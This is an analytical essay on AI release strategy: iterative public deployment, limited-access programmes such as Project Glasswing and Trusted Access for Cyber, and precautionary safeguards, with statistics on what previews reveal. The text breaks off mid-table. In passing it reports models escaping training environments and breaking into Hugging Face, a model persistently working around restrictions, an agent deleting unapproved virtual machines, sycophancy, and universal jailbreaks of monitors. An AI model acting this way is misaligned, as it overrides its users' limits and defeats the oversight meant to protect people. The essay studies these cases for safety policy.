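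The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI feared ChatGPT would be a dud, and quotes a senior researcher recalling that the system "couldn't even do arithmetic". The team had meant to shut the demo down after a month, according to a BG2Pod podcast interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Staff bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million within five days. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know the launch had happened.

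ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*. Its launch strongly supports one part of the doctrine, because even the people who built the system could not predict how the public would respond. But it is a poor example of a small step. The technical advance was modest, since the underlying GPT-3.5 models had finished training in early 2022, months before the launch, but a free and convenient chat window brought the technology to far more people. A developer can control how much more capable each model is and still misjudge how many people will use it.

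### What testers fail to foresee

The best evidence that real use cannot be simulated comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to developers and researchers in June 2020. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking.

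Existing academic tests had missed much of this. Some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about a system that writes freely, and others used prompts unlike those customers typed. OpenAI built new tests and filters from what it had observed, as the doctrine of early release predicts.

OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a private beta with a waiting list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which only some staff could use. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. Both cases show that developers can learn things from use that they don't learn from tests, but not that they have to open a system to everyone to do so. Some misuse, however, will probably appear only when strangers use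 the system.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Holding a model back can make the next release a larger change for the public. If a company improves its models steadily and releases one every three months, each release is a quarter of the change that a single yearly release would bring. With a yearly release, people would get all the new abilities at once, with no experience of the versions in between.

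This is an argument against withholding models while continuing to build better ones, so it does not apply to a company that also slows development. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model in November 2026, as Landymore reported, it did not build up unreleased abilities.

Frequent releases also do not guarantee small changes from one model to the next. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, whereas its long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. Experience with earlier models was likewise an incomplete guide to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

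Supporters can reply that when capability jumps, a developer can still give the much stronger model to a few people first. This is sensible, but it moves the doctrine a long way towards limited access, and it works only if the developer notices the jump before release, which requires testing.

Release may also fail to produce adaptation. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described an "immense" gap between what AI could do and how most people used it. People had access to the models but had not adapted to much of what the models could do. OpenAI's answer is that adaptation takes time, which is a reason to start early. But if new models keep arriving faster than people learn to use the old ones, the gap will keep growing.

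### Whether wide access helps defenders

The same model can help people defend a computer system or attack it. A developer that withholds the model may mostly deprive defenders, since attackers can steal it or find another. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company also reported that its Codex Security tool, released first as a private beta and then as a research preview, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities.

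The figure shows that defenders benefit, but not whether they benefit more than attackers. That depends on whether people can find and fix a weakness before someone exploits it. Software companies can sometimes issue a fix in hours, although their customers may take months to install it. Defences against a new disease take much longer to build. Altman accepts that very capable models could make it easier to create a pathogen, and calls for countermeasures across society that would work against any pathogen.

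The same question arose on a smaller scale with GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that releasing large text generators would help people detect fake news, because their generator, GROVER, was good at recognising its own output. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but found that a different type of model detected GPT-2 text better than GPT-2 did. They also pointed out that publishing a detector helps people evade it.

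OpenAI applies this argument only in part. On the day it defended broad access, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and offered it only to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. Ordinary customers still got general models with safeguards.

### Whether developers act on what they learn

OpenAI regularly bans accounts for misuse and publishes some of the cases. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on its bans of romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days.

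Other problems lasted longer. A spam program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write individual messages for about 80,000 websites. OODA Loop reports that the activity went unnoticed for four months, and that OpenAI closed the account only after the security firm SentinelOne told the company about it. OpenAI had feared a similar use of GPT-2 years earlier, but still did not catch this one quickly.

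The Decoder reported a more serious case in 2026. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, which the law did not require.

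Defenders of the doctrine can fairly say that without release nobody would know how often people make such requests, and that OpenAI has admitted some of its failures. In 2022 it wrote that it had been slow to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. According to Gizmodo, it acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said it was already working on the problem. But this admission followed press coverage of violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, so although use had revealed the weakness, people may already have been harmed.

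The examples suggest that developers do act on faults, especially visible and embarrassing ones, but they are much weaker evidence about faults that only the company can see. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those the company found and left alone, so they cannot estimate *L* from the cases it chooses to publish.

### Whether users agreed to be test subjects

A user's Scrapbox page, *ChatGPT*, preserves the notice that early ChatGPT users saw before they began. In it, OpenAI said it was offering a free research preview to gather feedback and make its systems safer. It warned that answers might be wrong or offensive and that trainers might read conversations, asked users not to share sensitive information, and said the system was not intended to give advice.

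OpenAI's notice was more candid than most software notices, and anyone who disliked the terms could leave. But users had fewer safeguards than volunteers in a drug trial. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the plan, and the notice did not say how long the trial would last or what the company would do if people got hurt. OpenAI could not have fully described the risks anyway, because the trial was partly meant to find unknown ones.

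Notices also leave users to protect themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Anthropic offered another form of computer use as a research preview in March 2026, it advised people not to give Claude access to sensitive data. Users who do not know which files the program can open may be unable to follow that advice.

The harder problem is that a notice on a login page cannot obtain consent from people who never use the system. The owners of websites that received AkiraBot's messages had not joined any preview, and neither had anyone who received a scam written with ChatGPT.

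One reply is that no product could meet a standard that required bystanders' permission. Drivers do not ask pedestrians before buying a new model of car, and societies protect bystanders through safety rules and liability. OpenAI also argues that gradual release lets people decide together what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low. Both arguments depend on institutions outside the company. If legislators cannot restrict a release, or act only after hundreds of millions of people rely on the product, people cannot refuse it based on what they have learned.

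### Competition and release dates

A developer that timed its releases to learn from them would release a system when it was ready to study the results, and would delay the next one until it had done so. Some launches do not appear to have been timed this way. Lenny's Newsletter describes the work that produced ChatGPT as a ten-day sprint and summarises Turley's approach as "maximally accelerated". ChatGPT was meant to be a free demo lasting a month, so its release could surely have waited until the safety staff knew about it.

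According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The release may have been a response to Anthropic, as the timing suggests, or a continuation of the access programme OpenAI had started in February, and the dates alone don't show which.

A better sign is whether findings ever change a company's plans, and sometimes they do. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model in 2026, and Constantin reports a further pause in September after an agent escaped its training environment. These pauses count against the claim that competition decides everything, but both involved models that the public did not yet have. Stopping is harder after a launch, when it means taking a product away from paying customers. OpenAI recognised the tension in 2022, when it wrote that more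 powerful systems would often need more time for evaluation and that this would mean giving up immediate profit.

### What supporters would test before any release

Iterative deployment has always left room for testing before release. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits. In 2025 it said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". It also said that before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer should examine how a malicious user could modify the model.

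Anthropic made a similar exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it did not propose to learn about from public use as it had with computer use. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it put its third level of safety and security measures in place, although it had not established that the model needed them.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability but still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Early release would gather evidence of safety through use, but for the most powerful systems their proposal requires that evidence beforehand. OpenAI had already said that where a model's risks outweigh its benefits, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed while keeping the AI itself private.

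## The case for limited access while review continues

People differ widely in what they would gain from a new model and in how much harm they might do with it. A developer can therefore give access first to those who would gain most, or whom it trusts most, attach conditions, and admit more people as evidence comes in. OpenAI described its computer security programme this way in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), writing that advanced tools should be broadly available to defenders but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

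The idea goes back to structured access, which Toby Shevlane proposed in a 2022 paper. People use the model through an interface that the developer controls, instead of receiving the model itself. According to Toh and Jain's summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Every hosted chatbot now works roughly like this. Newer programmes also offer different users different abilities through the same interface.

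The earlier comparison between waiting and releasing also applies to a limited preview. Suppose the chosen group would receive a share *b* of the benefit *D* and account for a share *s* of the expected harm. The harm needed to justify making this group wait is then *b*/*s* times the harm needed to justify delaying a general release. In the earlier example of a system that nobody could withdraw, the threshold for delaying a general release was 200 times the benefit. If the group would receive 30% of the benefit and account for 1% of the expected harm, the threshold for making it wait is 6,000 times the benefit. The case for limited access is therefore strongest where a few organisations can protect many people. It fails if the group leaks the model, because *s* is then no longer small.

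### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Computer security fits this description well, since billions of people depend on software that a small number of organisations maintain. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to build models with the same ability soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

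Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to attack. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the developer Willison (2026), quotes Anthropic's comparison on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181.

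Eleven companies and organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, examine compiled programs and simulate attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

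Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The preview gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but they could not fix them nearly as fast.

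On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release.

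One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and the user is told. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Outside testers paid by Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the British testers at AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

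The statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had been working on the classifiers for months and may have finished the last checks that week. But the company had not said in its posts in April, May and early June what test result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a standard or the company had changed its mind about what it needed.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

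OpenAI began its own programme two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack. Blocking all such requests hinders honest work, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Anthropic started with a short list of organisations, but by April OpenAI was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time.

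In May OpenAI added a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained this model mainly to refuse less often, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In the paper's examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published flaw, while a verified user gets the exploit for use on systems they are authorised to test. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target.

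OpenAI reorganised the programme in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. It measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the results were:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
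| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference for these requests because the model had also learned in training to refuse them. A developer that wants to loosen safeguards for a few users may therefore have to train a separate model for them.

### How conditional access works

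The developer first decides whom to admit. Anthropic initially picked organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do. By October 2026 it had moved closer to OpenAI's approach and was taking applications for three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
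| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Next, individuals verify their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. A company that wants Red Team Access must also prove that it does red teaming, for example with professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Because a thief with a stolen account would have the same access as its owner, Anthropic requires members of the upper tiers to use login methods that resist phishing. Their organisations must also run background checks.

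Approval covers only certain uses. By default, members may work on their own organisation's systems, but they need separate permission to serve customers. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic keeps records of use to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. If it sees violations, it may narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

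A developer can widen access by admitting more people or allowing more kinds of work. It can also share what the model produces without letting people use the model directly. Anthropic took this approach in August 2026, as it explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot give it their own instructions. This is safer because a malicious customer has far fewer chances to steer the model towards an attack.

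The criteria for widening access are much vaguer than those for joining. OpenAI expects access to broaden as identity checks and monitoring improve, and Anthropic made general release depend on stronger safeguards, but neither set a measurable threshold. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, publish what evidence each level of access requires. Until a developer supplied that evidence, its system would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move provisionally to a stricter tier.

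Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview available to everyone, and it did not do so. Its partners moved to Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5, and in October Anthropic assigned them to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, shows the same division. The public can use the model as Fable 5.2, and only vetted organisations can use it as Mythos 5.2. The restricted-access version has become a regular product with its own price list, although the US government had both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for a period.

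### Precautionary safeguards

A developer can also release a model to everyone but apply the safeguards it would use if the model were known to be dangerous. Companies do this when their tests cannot rule out a danger. As with a limited preview, the developer responds to uncertainty with tighter conditions, but these restrict what the model will do rather than who can use it.

In May 2025 Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in place for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The protections include classifiers that block a narrow range of questions about weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" capability in biology,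 although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Later evaluations gave both companies more reason for caution, but they tested newer models, so they do not show whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent needed the protections. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow range of questions was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than sophisticated models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

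OpenAI's approach to hacking risks developed similarly. Fortune (2026) reported that it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February with its strictest cyber safeguards, again without "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. By April, OpenAI was planning every new release as though it could reach the "High" level, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but below "Critical", the next level up. Days earlier it had delayed another model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI was willing to release a model under precautionary safeguards at the High level but not at the Critical level.

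Honest users bear much of the burden of this practice. A biologist whose questions go to a weaker model loses access to some of the new model's abilities, even if the danger turns out not to exist. Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad and says it wants to narrow them, which gives it some reason to keep testing. But a developer that is content with the stricter safeguards can indefinitely put off finding out whether the danger exists.

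### Advantages for the chosen few

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The first companies to get access included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could use a tool that many of their competitors could not buy. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer while most other banks did not have it.

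Supporters can answer that the benefits spread well beyond the partners, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer. This is a good reason to start with organisations that maintain widely used software, but a weaker one for favouring one bank or security company over another. Open applications are fairer than private lobbying, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Anthropic still makes most of the decisions, although it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for projects like Glasswing.

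### Defenders left outside

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's escaped models before it knew where the attack had come from. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on their own machines. Hugging Face pointed out that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, but it did not object to safeguards on hosted models in general.

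OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* said that Daybreak Blue closes the gap Hugging Face's staff had run into. It does so only for defenders who already have approval. The attacker moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, so even Anthropic's two-day target for its fastest review could be too slow for an organisation that applies after an attack begins. Small organisations without security staff are the least likely to apply in advance.

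### Partners as stand-ins for attackers

Glasswing partners wanted to find flaws in their own software and had no reason to trick the model into helping them. Their use also could not test safeguards against hacking, since the programme was meant to let them do work that such safeguards would block. A year without misuse by Apple or the Linux Foundation would be weak evidence about what a criminal could do with Fable 5.

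Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and had outside testers attack them before it released Fable 5, rather than relying on its partners to test them. Although these testers are fewer than real criminals and have less time, they are a better substitute for them than partners are, so AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak deserves more weight than the lack of trouble among partners. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

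### Scarcity as marketing

Willison pointed out on the day of the Glasswing announcement that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, though he thought the caution was justified. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it.

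AISI was one of the outside groups able to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones at a time when cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

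Epoch combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

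The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

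Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Its findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict access, because the clearest improvement was in writing exploits, the skill that would help attackers most. The findings also suggest that defenders outside Glasswing missed out on less than the partners' totals imply, since models they could already use were good at finding flaws. Many of these defenders lacked the money to run those models on the same scale and the staff to fix what they found.

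## What a provisional release can teach reviewers

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a few partners, and nobody reports any harm for two weeks. That is some evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the partners used the model and how likely anyone was to notice a harm.

If each use does harm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* uses in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* uses without harm, reviewers can therefore take 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the harm rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean record cannot rule out rates below 3/*n*. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of harms, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*).

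OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July 2026. The company did not publish how many partners took part or how much they used the models, so this example assumes their usage. If 20 organisations each ran 5,000 tasks a day, they would complete 1.3 million tasks. If monitoring found no harm in those tasks, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 2.3 per million uses. At that rate, a billion public uses a day would lead to about 2,300 harms a day. If monitoring caught only one harm in ten, the bound would be ten times higher, which would mean about 23,000 harms a day.

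The table shows how long it would take to rule out different harm rates if monitoring caught everything.

| Harm rate to rule out | Uses needed without harm | Time in the example preview | Time at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82 years | 3 days |

General release is a much faster way to learn about rare harms, but people have to suffer the harms first. If monitoring catches a fraction *d* of harms, an average of 1/*d* occur by the time it catches one, whatever the size of the release. For example, if it catches one in ten, the average is ten harms. The number grows if monitoring takes time to discover a harm, because people keep using a popular system in the meantime.

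### Why a real preview proves less

The bound applies only to the kinds of people and work in the sample. Partners are not attackers, so a lack of incidents among them gives no upper bound on the harm that attackers could do with the model.

Uses are not independent either. The 1.3 million tasks in the example come from only 20 organisations, and tasks from the same organisation resemble each other. If a fault appears either throughout an organisation's work or not at all, the real sample size is 20, and a clean record shows only that the fault affects fewer than about 14% of such organisations. Most faults probably fall between these extremes and full independence. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per organisation and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Here *m* is 65,000, so even with a correlation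 of 0.01, the 1.3 million tasks are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent ones. The bound is then 1.5 per thousand instead of 2.3 per million.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a preview lasts. Dependence on a chatbot that develops over three months will not show up in 13 days of data, and a company may not discover a break-in until long after it happened. For slow harms, reviewers should count only uses old enough for the harm to have appeared, and a short preview may have none.

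Finally, the public may get a different system from the one the partners used. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview available only through the API and Codex, the company's coding tool, whereas the general release also put the models in ChatGPT. The August supplement to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that four weeks after the general release, ChatGPT users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex users kept the July version. Two different models then had the same name, and evidence about one applied only partly to the other.

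### What OpenAI published about the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at first because the US government asked it to, but it also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest users could still do normal work. The company warned partners that the safeguards might block some legitimate requests or pause others for review, and planned to use their feedback to reduce these problems before wider release.

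OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview and another at general release. Most of the text and test results are the same in both. These are the main differences that bear on the safeguards:

| | Preview card, 26 June | General release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Blocking of potentially harmful hacking activity by Sol's safeguards | No comparison with earlier models | Roughly ten times more than earlier models' |
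| Tests by AISI | None reported | Hacking ability, sabotage, ease of monitoring, safeguards |
| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | Mentioned without details | Four private organisations, starting on 3 June |
| High-risk hacking examples that monitoring caught, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| The same, for users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| The same, for the model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| High-risk biology examples that monitoring caught, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |

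AISI's results are the most important addition. In its tests, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

The new card also gave readers reason to be less confident in the safeguards. In June, OpenAI reported that the best universal jailbreak from its automated search had succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after the company improved its defences. In July, it added that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. AISI had help that a criminal would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI had worked to fix those jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expected further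 testing to find similar ones.

None of this came from the partners' ordinary work, as far as the published record shows. The four private red-teaming organisations started more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI did not date AISI's rounds, so readers cannot tell which took place during the preview. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), credits trusted partners with helping to "pressure-test defenses", but neither it nor the July card attributes a particular finding or fix to them. The customer results in the announcement are about productivity. Lovable, whose software builds apps from written descriptions, reported that 15% fewer runs got stuck, for example.

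The July card also gives little information about how the stricter safeguards affected honest users. OpenAI acknowledged that they could create "friction for benign users", and it let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. But it gave no rate of mistaken blocks during the preview, so readers cannot tell how much of the tenfold increase in blocking fell on legitimate work. It also did not explain the small changes in the monitoring figures, which may reflect changes to the monitor, the test or both.

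OpenAI may have learned more from its partners than it published. It wrote a longer internal report on the safeguards and did not release details that could help attackers. The public evidence suggests that the preview helped mainly by giving testers another 13 days. A 13-day delay without partners would probably have produced the same safety findings.

Other corrections were unrelated to partners. The day after the preview began, OpenAI redrew several charts because it had combined the data inconsistently. On 3 August, almost four weeks after general release, it added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models.

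### Learning from the previous model's users

OpenAI learned more about GPT-5.6 Sol from past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. In a method called deployment simulation, it removed the last answer from each conversation and had Sol write a new one. Another system then checked the new answers for violations of OpenAI's rules. From the results, OpenAI predicted that the rate of forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and that the rate of bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

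Replaying real conversations avoids one weakness of laboratory tests, which is that models may recognise them. In the simulations, Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did this much more often in some other tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

OpenAI also simulated its staff's coding work, using another model to imitate the files and tools Sol would have used. From this simulation, OpenAI predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and it found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI knew about this kind of fault before any partner had the model.

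The method cannot show how people would respond to the new model or what new uses they would find for it, because OpenAI replaces only the last answer in each ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI also could not properly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had changed the method since making them. It says it will prioritise such checks for later models.

Deployment simulation weakens the case for releasing a new model early just to find common faults, because users' conversations with the previous model can reveal many of them. Supporters of early release can fairly reply that those conversations exist only because OpenAI released the previous model.

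### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. More than a million people joined its waiting list within two days. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, insisted that the year was still 2022, or threatened people who had revealed its hidden instructions. In a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

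In a review of the first week, Microsoft reported that chats of 15 or more questions could make the system repetitive or lead it to reply in an unintended tone. The company had not fully foreseen that people would chat for entertainment instead of searching for information. On 17 February it limited conversations to five turns, and a few days later began to relax the limit.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is doubtful, because Roose found the fault in one evening of chatting, and a paid tester could have done the same if asked to have a long personal conversation. There had also been a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from Sydney, a chatbot the company was then testing with some Bing users.

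The public added variety to the testing, because a million curious people will try things that a test plan leaves out. Some of them will also publish the results where the company cannot ignore them. Microsoft would not have learned of a problem from its own satisfaction figures, since 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem two years later and published an unusually detailed account of it. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this could be dangerous, for example to users' mental health.

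The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers with high scores. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

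The update went through these checks before release:

| Check | Result |
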